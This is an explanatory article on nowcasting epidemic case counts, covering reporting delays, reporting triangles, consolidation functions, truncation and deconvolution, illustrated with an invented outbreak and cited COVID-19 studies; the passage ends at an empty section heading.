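# Nowcasting epidemic case counts: estimating how complete recent data are

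## Why the latest case counts are always too low

Nowcasting means estimating how many people have fallen ill in the last few days from records that do not yet include all of them. Health agencies follow an outbreak with an epidemic curve, a chart of cases per day, and they usually date each case by the day symptoms began. A case can take days or weeks to reach the agency's database, so the chart shows too few cases for the most recent days, and the curve dips at its right-hand end even when the outbreak is growing.

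The standard correction uses past reporting delays. If 40% of cases are normally reported on the day symptoms begin, then 120 cases reported that day suggest a final total of about 300. The consolidation function gives this share for each number of days after onset. Statisticians first proposed methods of this kind for AIDS. Researchers developed many more during the COVID-19 pandemic and used such methods again for mpox in 2022, according to *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number* (Bizzotto, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2024).

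### The dates in a case's history

*Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows how delays add up for food poisoning. In its sample timeline, someone eats contaminated food on day 1, feels ill on day 3, and sees a doctor, who takes a sample, on day 5. The laboratory has a result on day 9 and should report it to the state or local health department. Shipping and genetic sequencing take another two weeks, so the illness isn't linked to a particular outbreak until day 23. The delay therefore depends on which count is used, since the laboratory result comes about six days after the first symptoms but the case takes about twenty days to be added to CDC's count for the outbreak.

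People infected with COVID-19 developed symptoms after about five days with the original strain, four with Delta and closer to three with Omicron, according to figures cited in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* (Harris, 2022). The delay after that depends on how soon the patient seeks care, how busy the testing sites are, and how long officials take to interview patients and to check and upload the data. In the United States, a report often goes from the laboratory to the local health department, then to the state, then to the national level. Each step adds a delay (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022, *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*).

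An agency can shorten some of the delay, but not all of it. In *How Should We Present the Epidemic Curve for COVID-19?*, Soucy, Buchan and Brown (2021) imagine a system in which test results are available and reported instantly, and the date symptoms began is always known. Counts for the latest days would still be too low, because people wait after symptoms begin before getting tested.

Nowcasting mainly uses two of these dates. The onset date, t, is the day symptoms began, and the report date is the day the case first appears in the surveillance database. The reporting delay, z, is the number of days between them.

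### Why agencies count by onset

An epidemic curve would ideally use the date of infection, since that is when transmission happened. That date is rarely known, and symptom onset is the nearest event surveillance systems can record. In Governing's *Georgians Turn to Public Health Data for Answers*, Benjamin Lopman, an infectious disease specialist at Emory University, said that dating cases by onset is generally the best way to track the spread of a disease.

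Later dates are affected by factors unrelated to the disease, such as how easy it is to get a test. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the effect as artificial noise that blurs the epidemiological signal. In South Korea, for example, confirmation dates bunched together after a mass screening in late February 2020, while onset dates showed exponential growth that began much earlier, according to *Re-estimation of basic reproduction number of COVID-19 based on the epidemic curve*.

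The choice of date can also move the peak. De Salazar, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data*, reconstructed the first wave in the Spanish regions of Madrid and Murcia. Cases peaked around 16 March 2020 by onset date, after correction for delays, but around 25–26 March by report date. Anyone who used report dates to judge a control measure would have placed the turning point more than a week late.

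Some cases have no onset date because the person had no symptoms, could not remember when they began, or was too ill to answer. In Madrid the onset date was missing for 53% of the 32,723 cases on record in late March 2020. Canadian surveillance systems deal with this by using an "episode date", which is the onset date if they have it and otherwise the earliest of the sample, laboratory test and report dates. "Reference date" is the general term for the date a system uses to place a case on the curve, and the arithmetic is the same whichever date it uses.

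### Snapshots and the reporting triangle

Because the database changes daily, a case count depends on both the day the cases began and the date of the database version used. A snapshot is the database as it stood on date D, and C_D(t) is the number of cases in that snapshot with onset on day t.

New York City's health department posted a new file every day in 2020, dating cases by when the test took place. The file posted on 21 July contained 9 cases for that date. The next day's file had 65 for the same date, and the one after that had 132. Harris subtracted each figure from the next to find that 9 cases had a delay of zero days, 56 had a delay of one day, and 67 had a delay of two. Repeating this for every date, with a row for each date and a column for each delay, produces a reporting triangle.

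The pattern is easier to see in a small, invented outbreak. Today is day 7. Every case reaches the database within three days of onset, so the count for each day is final three days later. This maximum delay is called the consolidation horizon, H, so here H = 3. The figures in parentheses are cases that have occurred but have not yet been reported.

| Onset day | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | In today's snapshot | Final count |
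|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 54 | 33 | 21 | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 56 | 48 | 32 | 14 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 70 | 56 | 36 | 18 | 180 | 180 |
| 5 | 84 | 60 | 40 | (16) | 184 | 200 |
| 6 | 96 | 72 | (48) | (24) | 168 | 240 |
| 7 | 120 | (90) | (60) | (30) | 120 | 300 |

The number of people falling ill has risen every day, reaching 300 on day 7, but in today's snapshot the outbreak seems to have peaked on day 5 and since dropped by about a third.

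The missing cases are those with longer delays, so they are not a random sample. If today is day 7, the database can only contain day 7 cases with a delay of zero days and day 6 cases with a delay of zero or one. The rest are absent because not enough time has passed for them to be reported. Statisticians call this right truncation. The later addition of the missing cases is called backfill.

One way to spot a false peak is to look at earlier snapshots, which anybody can rebuild from the triangle.

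| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of day 5 | 100 | 120 | 136 | 126 | 84 | | |
| Snapshot of day 6 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 162 | 144 | 96 | |
| Snapshot of day 7 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 184 | 168 | 120 |
| Final counts | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 | 240 | 300 |

On day 5, cases appeared to have peaked on day 3. On day 6 the peak appeared to be on day 4, and on day 7 it appeared to be on day 5. The apparent peak is always two days old because of reporting delays.

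The share of cases missing from the first count varies widely between systems. In weekly counts that Beesley and colleagues built from records of dengue fever in Puerto Rico, the first week's figure included only about 5% of the eventual cases. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first report already included roughly 70–90%. Although most English laboratory results for norovirus, a stomach bug, arrive within seven days of the sample, about 20% of the samples from a given week are still unreported when the week ends, according to Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. First counts of influenza-like illness were sometimes higher than the final ones, however, and in Vermont in the 2017–2018 season the numbers often fell with each revision.

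A nowcast estimates the numbers in parentheses, or at least the total for each row. The 300 people in day 7's row are already ill, and anyone can check the estimate against the count on day 10, when the row is complete. A forecast made today covers day 8 and after, and many of the people in it are still well. But the forecast also needs a nowcast, or something like it, because a model that uses 184, 168 and 120 without correction will project the decline onwards. Beesley and colleagues warn that uncorrected delays often make forecasts too low.

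A nowcast estimates only the final count in the database, written C*(t), which also leaves out people who never get tested.

### Publishing the incomplete days, or dropping them

Few agencies nowcast. The examples Johnson and colleagues list include the Massachusetts health department, the Dutch public health institute and CDC, which show nowcasts on their public dashboards, and the UK Health Security Agency, which uses them internally. They write that most other agencies either show the data uncorrected or leave out the most recent counts.

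Both habits appear in a single paper from the first weeks of the pandemic in Europe. In *The early phase of the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy*, Cereda, Tirani and colleagues (2020) drew the region's onset curve from data up to 8 March and noted in the caption that delays partly explained the fall in the last few days. When they estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, they left out every case with onset after 25 February, which excluded the last twelve days of data from an epidemic then only weeks old.

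Publishing every count, including the incomplete ones, is transparent, but it leaves readers to correct for the missing cases. New York's snapshot of 26 September 2020 showed 456 cases for 21 September, almost level with the July peak of 457, but only 11 for 26 September. The health department advised readers on its website that recent data were incomplete, but that didn't help them tell whether the 11 would rise to 100 or 500.

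Some readers miss the warning. According to Soucy and colleagues, public officials in Georgia and Iowa misread onset curves and used them to justify loosening restrictions. Their own example is Ontario, where on 1 April 2020 the curve by episode date appeared to have peaked in mid-March and to be falling fast. The database then contained 2,793 cases. By 20 May it contained 5,922 for the same period, and the revised curve rose throughout March. The distortion also tends to be worst when accurate counts matter most, because a region overwhelmed by cases takes longer to test and report them.

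Dropping the latest days avoids the false peak. In the invented outbreak, an agency that waits for complete counts would publish 100, 120, 150 and 180. These figures and their upward trend are correct, but the newest figure is three days old, and the daily count has since risen from 180 to 300. Slower reporting makes this delay longer. Italy's official estimates of the reproduction number referred to a date 14 days earlier.

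An agency that cuts off the last three days also loses information about the trend. Days 5 to 7 account for 472 of the 1,022 cases in today's snapshot. The column for delay 0 shows that same-day reports have risen every day (40, 54, 56, 70, 84, 96, 120), which is hard to reconcile with a peak on day 5 unless reporting has suddenly become faster.

### The same outbreak by report date

Another way to avoid this problem is to count cases by report date instead of onset date, which means adding up the triangle along its diagonals. On day 7 the database gained 120 cases with onset that day, 72 from day 6, 40 from day 5 and 18 from day 4, for a total of 250. The same sum gives 149 for day 4, 184 for day 5 and 206 for day 6. (Days 1 to 3 would need cases with onset before day 1, which the example leaves out.) These totals rise every day, with no peak, and later reports cannot add to them.

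The simulated epidemic in nfidd's course page *Nowcasting concepts* behaves the same way. On its 70th day, onsets seem to level off or even fall while reports rise sharply. Ontario's real data also followed this pattern. Counted by report date, the province's total up to 1 April barely changed between the two snapshots, from 2,793 to 2,772, and the curve showed the rise in March as it happened. Soucy and colleagues conclude that charts meant to inform the public in real time can use the report date, and that onset curves are more useful in retrospect.

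Counts are stable in this way only when they are grouped by the date a case enters the analyst's database. Counts by any earlier date are still subject to truncation. In Bavaria, a case goes first to a local health office and then to the state authority. Counts by the state's report date do not change afterwards, but counts by the local date can still grow because some cases take several days to reach the state authority, as *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* explains.

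A report-date curve also reflects the working habits of the people who report cases. If the office in the example had closed on day 6 and entered that day's cases on day 7, the last three figures would be 184, 0 and 456. Testing sites that send their results in batches cause similar false surges. The curve also falls when surveillance breaks down. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the 278 infections confirmed in one week near the end of September were the lowest weekly count since mid-June. CIDRAP's *DR Congo Ebola cases grow, deaths top 4,000* reports that Wessam Mankoula of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention cautioned that the decline might partly reflect underreporting, because insecurity and local resistance were keeping his teams from working in several areas.

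Even with perfectly regular reporting, a curve of cases by report date doesn't show how many people fall ill each day. A hospital needs that number to plan its beds, because those are the patients who will arrive. The 250 cases reported on day 7 include 130 people who fell ill on earlier days, while the total number who fell ill on day 7 is 300.

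## What a consolidation function measures

On day 7 of the invented outbreak, the database held 120 of the 300 people who fell ill that day, or 40%. It held 168 of the 240 who fell ill on day 6 (70%), 184 of the 200 from day 5 (92%) and all 180 from day 4. Listed by the number of days since onset, these percentages make up the consolidation function for that snapshot. Bizzotto and colleagues define it as a ratio of two counts for the same onset date:

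π_D(z) = C_D(D − z) / C*(D − z)

Here z is the number of days since onset, so D − z is the onset date. The top of the fraction is the count in the snapshot, and the bottom is the final count. With D = 7 and z = 2, the onset date is day 5 and the ratio is 184/200.

The idea has no standard name. Bizzotto and colleagues call it the "consolidation distribution", and others call it the "cumulative reporting delay distribution". Beesley and colleagues call 1/π, the number by which to multiply a count, the "reporting factor". A share π of 40% gives a reporting factor of 2.5.

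### From a share to a probability

A case with onset z days ago is in today's snapshot only if its reporting delay was z days or less. The ratio is therefore the fraction of eventually reported cases with a delay of at most z. If every case has the same probability p(k) of taking k days, the expected fraction is

π(z) = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(z)

A consolidation function gives the cumulative probability that a case reaches the database within z days of onset. In the example, the probabilities of a delay of zero, one, two and three days are about 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the cumulative probabilities are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative values gives the probability of each delay. For example, 90% minus 70% gives the 20% of cases that take exactly two days.

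The same curve shows how long an agency has to wait for reasonably complete counts. The consolidation lag is the smallest number of days at which the share reaches a chosen level F:

T = min{z : π(z) ≥ F}

In the example, the lag is one day for F = 50%, two days for 90% and three for 95%. The 50% lag is the median reporting delay. An agency that requires 90% would treat day 5 as the latest usable date in the day 7 snapshot.

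Italy's COVID-19 surveillance was much slower. Between late June 2020 and the end of 2021, Bizzotto and colleagues found median lags of 3 days for 10% of cases, 6 days for 50%, 8 days for 70% and 13 days for 90%. The 90% lag mostly stayed between 7 and 17 days. On 1 April 2021 it was 16 days, so 16 March was the most recent onset date with at least 90% of its cases reported.

The lag is measured in whole days, so a small difference in the data can change it by a full day. For onset days 1 to 4 of the example combined, the database held 496 of 550 cases after two days, or 90.2%. If two of those 496 cases had taken three days to arrive, the share after two days would have been 89.8%, and the 90% lag would have been three days instead of two.

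### One day's share and the usual share

The next table shows each row of the reporting triangle as shares of its final count. On day 7, nobody could have filled in the rows for the last three onset days, because their final counts were still unknown.

| Onset day | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 73% | 90% | 100% |
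| 3 | 37% | 69% | 91% | 100% |
| 4 | 39% | 70% | 90% | **100%** |
| 5 | 42% | 72% | **92%** | 100% |
| 6 | 40% | **70%** | 90% | 100% |
| 7 | **40%** | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Days 1–4 together | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

On day 3 the database immediately received 56 of 150 cases (37%), which is the realised share for that day. Over days 1 to 4 it immediately received 220 of 550 cases (40%), which is an estimate of the expected share. Beesley and colleagues define π as the expected share, while the ratio at the start of this section gives the realised share.

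Calculating the final count exactly requires the realised share, but a nowcast can only use an estimate of the expected share. Dividing 56 by 37.3% gives the final count of 150, but the 37.3% can only be calculated once that count is known. Dividing by 40% gives 140, which is about 7% too low.

The likely gap between the two shares depends on the number of cases. The documentation for baselinenowcast, an R package by Johnson and colleagues, at one point treats each case as an independent draw, which means the number reported so far follows a binomial distribution. With 150 cases and an expected share of 40%, the first count would have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, or 4 percentage points. The standard deviation would be nearly 13 points with 15 cases and only 0.4 points with 15,000. Real shares usually vary more because delays come in batches, as when a laboratory's file arrives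 a day late and delays all of its cases.

### Following one day's cases, or reading one snapshot

Each row of the table follows the people who fell ill on one day through successive snapshots. The row for day 5 goes from 42% to 72%, 92% and, on day 8, 100%. The bold figures, 40%, 70%, 92% and 100%, all come from the day 7 snapshot, and each belongs to a different onset date.

A nowcast has to divide by the figures on the bold diagonal, but past data provide only complete rows. Bizzotto and colleagues average 30 recent rows and use the result instead. This works, on average, only if reporting speed stays the same.

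Suppose a new electronic system had started on day 7 and brought in 75% of that day's cases the same day. The snapshot would run 75%, 70%, 92%, 100%. It would drop from 75% to 70% even though nobody had deleted a record, and no group of patients was reported in that pattern. An analyst who still divided by 40% would turn 225 same-day reports into a nowcast of about 560, when the true figure is 300.

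Reporting delays often change. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, found that the delay from symptom onset to report in the United States fell sharply in the second half of 2020 and then more slowly until June 2021. Bizzotto and colleagues point out that delays can also change when people become more or less inclined to see a doctor.

### Complete counts can still miss most infections

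Suppose 400 people fell ill on day 1 of the invented outbreak, and 300 of them never took a test. The final count is still 100, and the curve still climbs from 40% to 100%, even though the count leaves out three-quarters of the patients.

The share of infections that become reported cases is called ascertainment. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024) model it separately from reporting delay in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, using one term for the proportion of infections that become reported cases and another for how long the reports take. If day 1's ascertainment was 25% and its same-day completeness was 40%, the database had records of 10% of the people who fell ill that day (0.25 × 0.40). The consolidation function corrects only for the 40% completeness.

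If the share of infections that are reported stays constant, final counts rise and fall in proportion to infections. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* explains that estimates of the reproduction number then stay accurate, although their stated uncertainty will be too small.

A change in ascertainment is more serious. If it had dropped to 20% by day 7, the 300 final cases would represent 1,500 people. The number falling ill would have grown 3.75-fold since day 1 while the final counts only tripled, and even a perfect nowcast would not show the difference. According to Lison and colleagues, a slow drift in ascertainment causes a small but lasting bias in the estimated reproduction number, and a sudden jump causes a larger but temporary one.

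Correcting for ascertainment requires other evidence, such as surveys or assumptions about how the disease spreads. Jahja and colleagues consider those assumptions hard to substantiate, so they estimate only the symptomatic infections that will eventually appear in case reports. A nowcast based on a consolidation function has the same target.

A fall in ascertainment can make reporting look faster. Suppose clinics had refused to test people who came late, so that the ten slowest of day 1's 100 cases never entered the database. The final count would be 90, and the curve would run 44%, 78%, 100%, even though no result had arrived any sooner.

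### "Final" depends on the horizon

An analyst can produce the same three figures by shortening the consolidation horizon H. If H is two days instead of three, the final count for day 1 leaves out the ten cases that took three days, so the first share rises from 40/100 to 40/90, or 44%. In general, shortening the horizon divides every share by the old curve's value at the new horizon, here 90%.

This is fine as long as the analyst remembers what the nowcast now estimates. Dividing day 7's 120 cases by 44.4% gives 270, which is the correct total for cases that arrive within two days (120 + 90 + 60). Another 30 will arrive on the third day.

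The choice of cutoff has little effect when few delays are long. In an example from the documentation of epiforecasts, a group that publishes epidemic-modelling software, the median delay is about five days. Cutting the distribution off at 14 days instead of 30 discards about 2% of the probability, and rescaling the rest to add up to 100% makes each remaining share about 2% larger.

For some diseases, many cases are reported after any convenient horizon. In *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, Harris estimated that 42,670 people in the United States had been diagnosed by 31 March 1987, but CDC had received 33,350 reports by then. He estimated that about 23% of cases took seven months or more to be reported and about 5% took more than three years. A curve with a three-year horizon would therefore reach 100% while about 5% of cases were still unreported.

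Careful handling of the data can't remove this limit, because records show only delays that have had time to occur. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) faced a similar problem with people who had caught HIV from transfusions. They had records only for patients who had already developed AIDS, and found that such data made it hard to estimate the total number of people infected or the percentiles of the time from infection to illness. Similarly, a surveillance database shows what share of the cases reported within H days had arrived by day z, but not how many cases take longer than H days to be reported.

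Bizzotto and colleagues call the horizon "an abstraction" because an agency could in principle update an old count at any time. They used 30 days for Italy. Analysts normally choose the horizon by checking how long past counts took to stop changing.

The horizon has to stay the same throughout, whatever its length. baselinenowcast includes only cases reported within the horizon in its final counts. *Example nowcast performance evaluation for model specification*, a guide from the epinowcast project, applies the same limit when it compares nowcasts with later data, because the counts for older nowcasts would otherwise have had longer to grow.

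Lison and colleagues add that analysts should drop cases with delays longer than the maximum rather than record them as having the maximum delay. In the example with H = 2, recording day 1's ten slowest cases as two-day delays would raise day 1's two-day column from 20 to 30. But in the day 7 snapshot, the 16 slowest cases from day 5 have not arrived yet, so day 5's two-day column would still hold 40, and day 5 would look complete when it wasn't.

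### Cases that staff remove, redate or cannot date

Completeness can exceed 100% when a count is revised down. If the database holds 100 cases for some day and staff later find that eight are duplicates, the final count is 92 and the earlier completeness was 100/92, or 109%.

A completeness of 109% can't be a probability, but it still works as a correction, because dividing the count of 100 by 1.09 gives 92, the number of real cases. Two errors can also cancel. If 12 of the 92 real cases have yet to arrive and the file contains 12 duplicates, the count is 92 and completeness is 100%, although the list of patients is wrong.

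Besides removing duplicates, staff may remove a case from an onset date because they decide that the patient didn't have the disease or had no symptoms, or because they are correcting a typing error. Such removals were frequent enough in Italy that the estimated curve fell at some point for 210 of the 551 reporting dates Bizzotto and colleagues studied.

A curve that rises and falls also makes the consolidation lag ambiguous. For example, a curve that runs 60%, 95%, 115%, 109%, 100% first reaches 90% after one day, so the usual definition gives a lag of one day, but the next day's count is 15% too high. Bizzotto and colleagues tested an alternative definition, which uses the day the curve enters the range from 90% to 110% for the last time. That gives a lag of three days. On the 210 Italian dates, the alternative raised the median 90% lag only from 12 to 13 days, but it raised the upper end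 of the range from 15 to 26 days.

Some software removes the problem before estimating anything. In a reporting triangle, the eight duplicates appear as a negative entry, for example 60, 40, −8. baselinenowcast's *preprocess_negative_values* function sets the −8 to zero and subtracts 8 from the previous entry, leaving 60, 32, 0. The total is still 92, but the curve now runs 65%, 100%, 100% instead of 65%, 109%, 100%, so it no longer falls. However, if the pattern continues, a new count of 100 one day after onset will also contain duplicates, and dividing it by 100% leaves them in. The package's documentation advises against the function when analysts want corrections to remain visible as negative probabilities.

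Redating causes a similar problem without changing the number of patients. Suppose the database has 50 cases for Monday and 50 for Tuesday, with none missing. Interviewers then learn that five of Tuesday's patients fell ill on Monday. The final counts are 55 and 45, so the earlier ones were 91% and 111% complete. Canada's episode date makes such revisions likely, because a case can first be listed under its sample date and then move when staff learn the onset date.

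Cases without an onset date don't appear on an onset curve, so they are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Lison and colleagues note that analysts can count them only by report date. In the public file of American COVID-19 cases that CDC released in September 2021, Jahja and colleagues found no onset date in 53.6% of the 29.9 million rows. Local health authorities had announced about 39.4 million cases by then, so an onset curve drawn from the file would have covered only about 35% of them, even if every day on it were 100% complete. Some of the rest had no symptoms and so no onset to record. Some models fill in the missing dates, which requires assumptions about how the undated cases differ from the dated ones.

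When an onset date is recorded late, the delay can be measured in two ways. Suppose a case enters the database on day 2 with no onset date, and an interviewer establishes on day 6 that symptoms began on day 1. The onset and entry dates in the patient's record give a delay of one day, but the case is first included in the count for day 1 in the snapshot of day 6, five days after onset. Because π compares counts in snapshots, it reflects the five-day delay. A curve built from the dates in finished patient records would make recent counts look more complete than they are.

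The recorded dates can also be misleading. Jahja and colleagues learned from CDC that a missing report date was sometimes filled in with the onset date, which turned an unknown delay into a delay of zero. If day 1's ten slowest cases in the example had been filled in this way, the same-day share would have been 50% instead of 40%. In the American file, nearly all of California's fully dated cases had a delay of zero, while none of Delaware's did. Jahja and colleagues excluded all cases with a delay of zero.

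### Truncation and deconvolution

The correction applies to counts that are already sorted by onset date. It scales up the counts for the latest days without moving any case to another date. The *nowcast* function in the R package estimateR makes this correction by dividing each day's count by the probability that a case from that day has been observed. By default, it discards any day for which that probability is 33% or less, because the result would be too uncertain.

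Many health departments publish only counts by report date, which mix people who fell ill on different days. Recovering the onset curve from them is called deconvolution, and it uses the individual delay probabilities instead of their running total. The number of reports expected on day t is

p(0) × onsets on day t + p(1) × onsets on day t − 1 + p(2) × onsets on day t − 2 + …

For day 7 of the example this is 0.4 × 300 + 0.3 × 240 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.1 × 180 = 250, which matches the total by report date. Deconvolution works backwards from the 250. If the earlier onset counts are known, subtracting the 130 reports they account for leaves 120, and dividing that by 0.4 gives 300 onsets on day 7.

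Working backwards magnifies errors. Ten extra reports on day 7 would raise the estimate for that day by 25, to 325. The next day's estimate would then be about 19 too low, because the calculation would subtract too much. On its own, the method turns ordinary noise into a jagged curve, so Jahja and colleagues add a penalty that favours smooth curves.

Two popular shortcuts avoid the equations, and *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes both as simple but mathematically incorrect. Suppose 100 people all fall ill on day 10 and, with the example's delays, 40, 30, 20 and 10 of them are reported on days 10 to 13. One shortcut moves every report back by the average delay, which is one day here, so it puts 40 of the patients on day 9, before anybody was ill. The other subtracts a randomly chosen delay from each report date, which on average puts only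 30 people on day 10 and scatters the other 70 between day 7 and day 13. Both shortcuts flatten real peaks, and the random one flattens them more. An onset-based snapshot on day 10 would hold 40 cases, all under the right date, and dividing by 40% would give 100.

Deconvolution is still useful where nobody has recorded onset dates. In *Reporting delays*, Ma, Van Mieghem and Kitsak (2023) used published national and regional totals, without individual delays. They looked for the delay distributions that best aligned the numbers of infectious people, recoveries and deaths. In Spain's first wave, the reported number of infectious people peaked 22 days after daily deaths, but after deconvolution the peaks coincided. The method can find only the differences between the delays, because shifting all three series by the same number of days fits equally well.

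Deconvolution also does not remove the need to deal with truncation. Most of the reports about people who fell ill today will arrive in the coming days, so the latest part of a deconvolved curve is based on very little data. Jahja and colleagues found that this part fluctuated widely, and they stabilized it with extra smoothing and other signals, including insurance claims and Google searches about loss of smell.

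Even when onset dates are available, an analyst who wants infection dates needs to correct for truncation to complete the onset curve, then use deconvolution to move the curve back by the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Lison and colleagues prefer to start from onset dates because the incubation period is shorter than the full delay from infection to report and generally doesn't depend on the reporting system.

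## Estimating the curve from onset dates that are already complete

The simplest estimate of today's consolidation function is an average of the curves for past onset dates whose counts have stopped changing. Bizzotto and colleagues developed such a procedure for Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It is a variant of a method Lawless published in 1994 and makes no assumption about the curve's shape.

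### Averaging past curves

The procedure has two settings: the horizon H, and N, the number of past onset dates to average. On date D, the analyst works through four steps:

1. Take the N most recent onset dates that are at least H days old. These run from D − H back to D − H − (N − 1).
2. For each one, look up its count in every snapshot from the onset date itself to H days later.
3. Divide each of those counts by the last one, which gives a curve that ends at 100%.
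4. Average the N curves, one delay at a time.

In symbols, the curve for onset date s is

p_s(z) = C_{s+z}(s) / C_{s+H}(s)

and the estimate of π_D(z) is the plain mean of p_s(z) over the N dates. The bottom of the fraction is always the count exactly H days after onset, even when today's snapshot has a newer figure for that date. Every date has therefore had the same time to fill up.

For 1 April 2021, Bizzotto and colleagues used H = 30 and N = 30. The newest onset date they could treat as complete was 2 March. They took its count from each snapshot between 2 March and 1 April and divided each count by the 1 April count. The oldest of the thirty dates was 1 February. For that date, they took the counts from the snapshots of 1 February to 3 March and divided them by the 3 March count. The calculation used 60 daily snapshots. On 2 April the window moved forward a day, dropping 1 February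 and adding 3 March.

In the invented outbreak, H is three days, so on day 7 the complete onset dates are days 1 to 4. The four same-day shares are 40%, 45%, 37.3% and 38.9%, and their mean is 40.3%. Repeating this for delays of one, two and three days gives the curve 0.403, 0.705, 0.902 and 1.

### Counting every day equally, or every case

An analyst could also add up the cases before dividing, as in the combined shares for days 1 to 4 given earlier. That pooled curve is 0.400, 0.704, 0.902 and 1, almost the same as the average. Johnson and colleagues describe this version for complete data, dividing the sum of each column of the reporting triangle by the total number of cases.

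The two results differ because the days have different weights:

| Onset day | Final count | Same-day share | Weight in the average | Weight after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40.0% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 120 | 45.0% | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 150 | 37.3% | 25% | 27% |
| 4 | 180 | 38.9% | 25% | 33% |

Day 2 had unusually fast reporting and a below-average case count, so pooling reduces its influence and the estimate falls slightly. In general, the pooled share equals the average share plus a correction term, which is the covariance between a day's count and its share divided by the mean count. If busy days and quiet days have the same reporting speed, the covariance is zero and the two methods agree.

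The average of the daily shares and the pooled share can differ widely when a surge slows reporting. Suppose one day has 100 cases, 50 of them reported the same day, and another has 900, with 270 reported the same day. The average share is 40%, but the pooled share is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. If today's first count is 300, the average share gives a nowcast of 750 and the pooled share gives about 940. Which is better depends on whether today is more like the quiet day or the busy one. Pooling gives more weight to the most recent dates during growth, because they have the most cases, and to the oldest dates during a decline.

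Small counts are a good reason to pool. A day with two cases can only have a same-day share of 0%, 50% or 100%, yet a plain average gives that share as much weight as one based on 2,000 cases. A day with no cases has no share, so the analyst has to skip it. Suppose three days have 200 cases each and a fourth has two, and each case independently has a 40% chance of a same-day report. The pooled estimate then has a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 9 for the plain average.

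The argument for pooling is weaker when counts are large. Because delays come in batches, a day with 5,000 cases provides little more evidence than a day with 500. Pooling would let a few bad days during a peak dominate the curve, so the plain average may be safer.

### How many dates to average

Averaging over more onset dates makes the estimate more precise. The four same-day shares in the example have a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, so their mean has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With sixteen such dates, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, provided the shares varied independently from day to day.

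Using only complete onset dates means relying on older data. With H = 30 and N = 30, the average onset date in the window is about 44 days before the day of the nowcast. On 1 April 2021, the curve described people who had fallen ill in mid-February on average, but the nowcast applied it to people who fell ill in late March. If reporting had sped up for everybody who fell ill from 3 March onwards, the first onset date with faster reporting would have entered the average on 2 April, and the last with slower reporting would have left it on 1 May.

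A larger N also delays the first estimate, which is possible only H + N − 1 days after the first snapshot. For Italy, the delay was 59 days. Daily snapshots began on 1 May 2020, so the first nowcast was for 29 June. In the example, the delay is six days, so four complete curves are first available to average on day 7.

Johnson and colleagues tested how the amount of history affected nowcasts of German COVID-19 hospital admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. They measured error with the weighted interval score, which penalises both missing the final count and giving a needlessly wide range. Their standard version used 120 past dates, half of them to estimate the delays. Doubling the history reduced the error by 6%, and halving it increased the error by 8%. Among children under five, who had the fewest admissions, doubling reduced the error by 11% and halving increased it by 16%. These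 results are only a rough guide to N, because the standard version also uses incomplete dates and changing the history affected how the package calculated uncertainty as well as delays.

Using more history didn't always help in the German data, and Johnson and colleagues suggest there may be no single best window length. A long window smooths out noise but is slow to reflect real changes in the delay.

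Their norovirus data show that using older data can make a nowcast much less accurate. Laboratories often report at different speeds on different days of the week, which can be handled by estimating a separate curve for each day. But each week contains only one Monday, so these curves need data from further back to have as many examples. The standard norovirus nowcast used the last 56 days. With separate weekday curves, the error was 51% higher using 11 weeks of data and 26% higher using about 56 weeks, which gave 56 examples of each weekday. Johnson and colleagues think the delays had shifted too much over those longer periods. In the German data, where weekday differences were more important, separate curves reduced the error by 7%.

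### How long to wait before calling a count final

The choice of H is slightly circular, because the right value depends on the delays the analyst is trying to measure. Bizzotto and colleagues therefore checked their choice of 30 days afterwards. For each of the 560 onset dates from 1 May 2020 to 11 November 2021, they compared the count H days after onset with the count in a much later version of the database, for every H from 1 to 50. Both the average percentage error and the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, levelled off once H was above 20 days. So 30 days was long enough, and 20 might nearly have been. An analyst in the summer of 2020 could not have run this check, because it needs the final counts.

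When Bizzotto and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other combinations of 20, 30 and 40 days for H and N, the consolidation lags at 50%, 70% and 90% completeness barely changed, and nor did the accuracy of the reproduction numbers calculated from the nowcasts. The shortest combination, 20 and 20, can produce an estimate after 39 days, compared with 79 days for 40 and 40, so shorter settings look attractive for a new surveillance system. But these results summarise national counts over almost eighteen months. Results for a small region with few daily cases would probably be more sensitive to N.

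Other systems need different horizons. Johnson and colleagues used 14 days for English norovirus results and 40 for German hospital admissions, whose counts sometimes took months to settle fully. A guide from the epinowcast project uses 25 days for synthetic American-style surveillance data in which some reports arrive more than fifteen months after the event. The guide advises analysts to consider how the data were produced as well as how the delays are distributed, because a delay of more than a few weeks may be a typing error.

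H can also be set too high. Each extra day makes every date in the window a day older, so a horizon long enough to include the most delayed report may produce a curve from a different phase of the epidemic.

### Using published totals: Spain in June 2020
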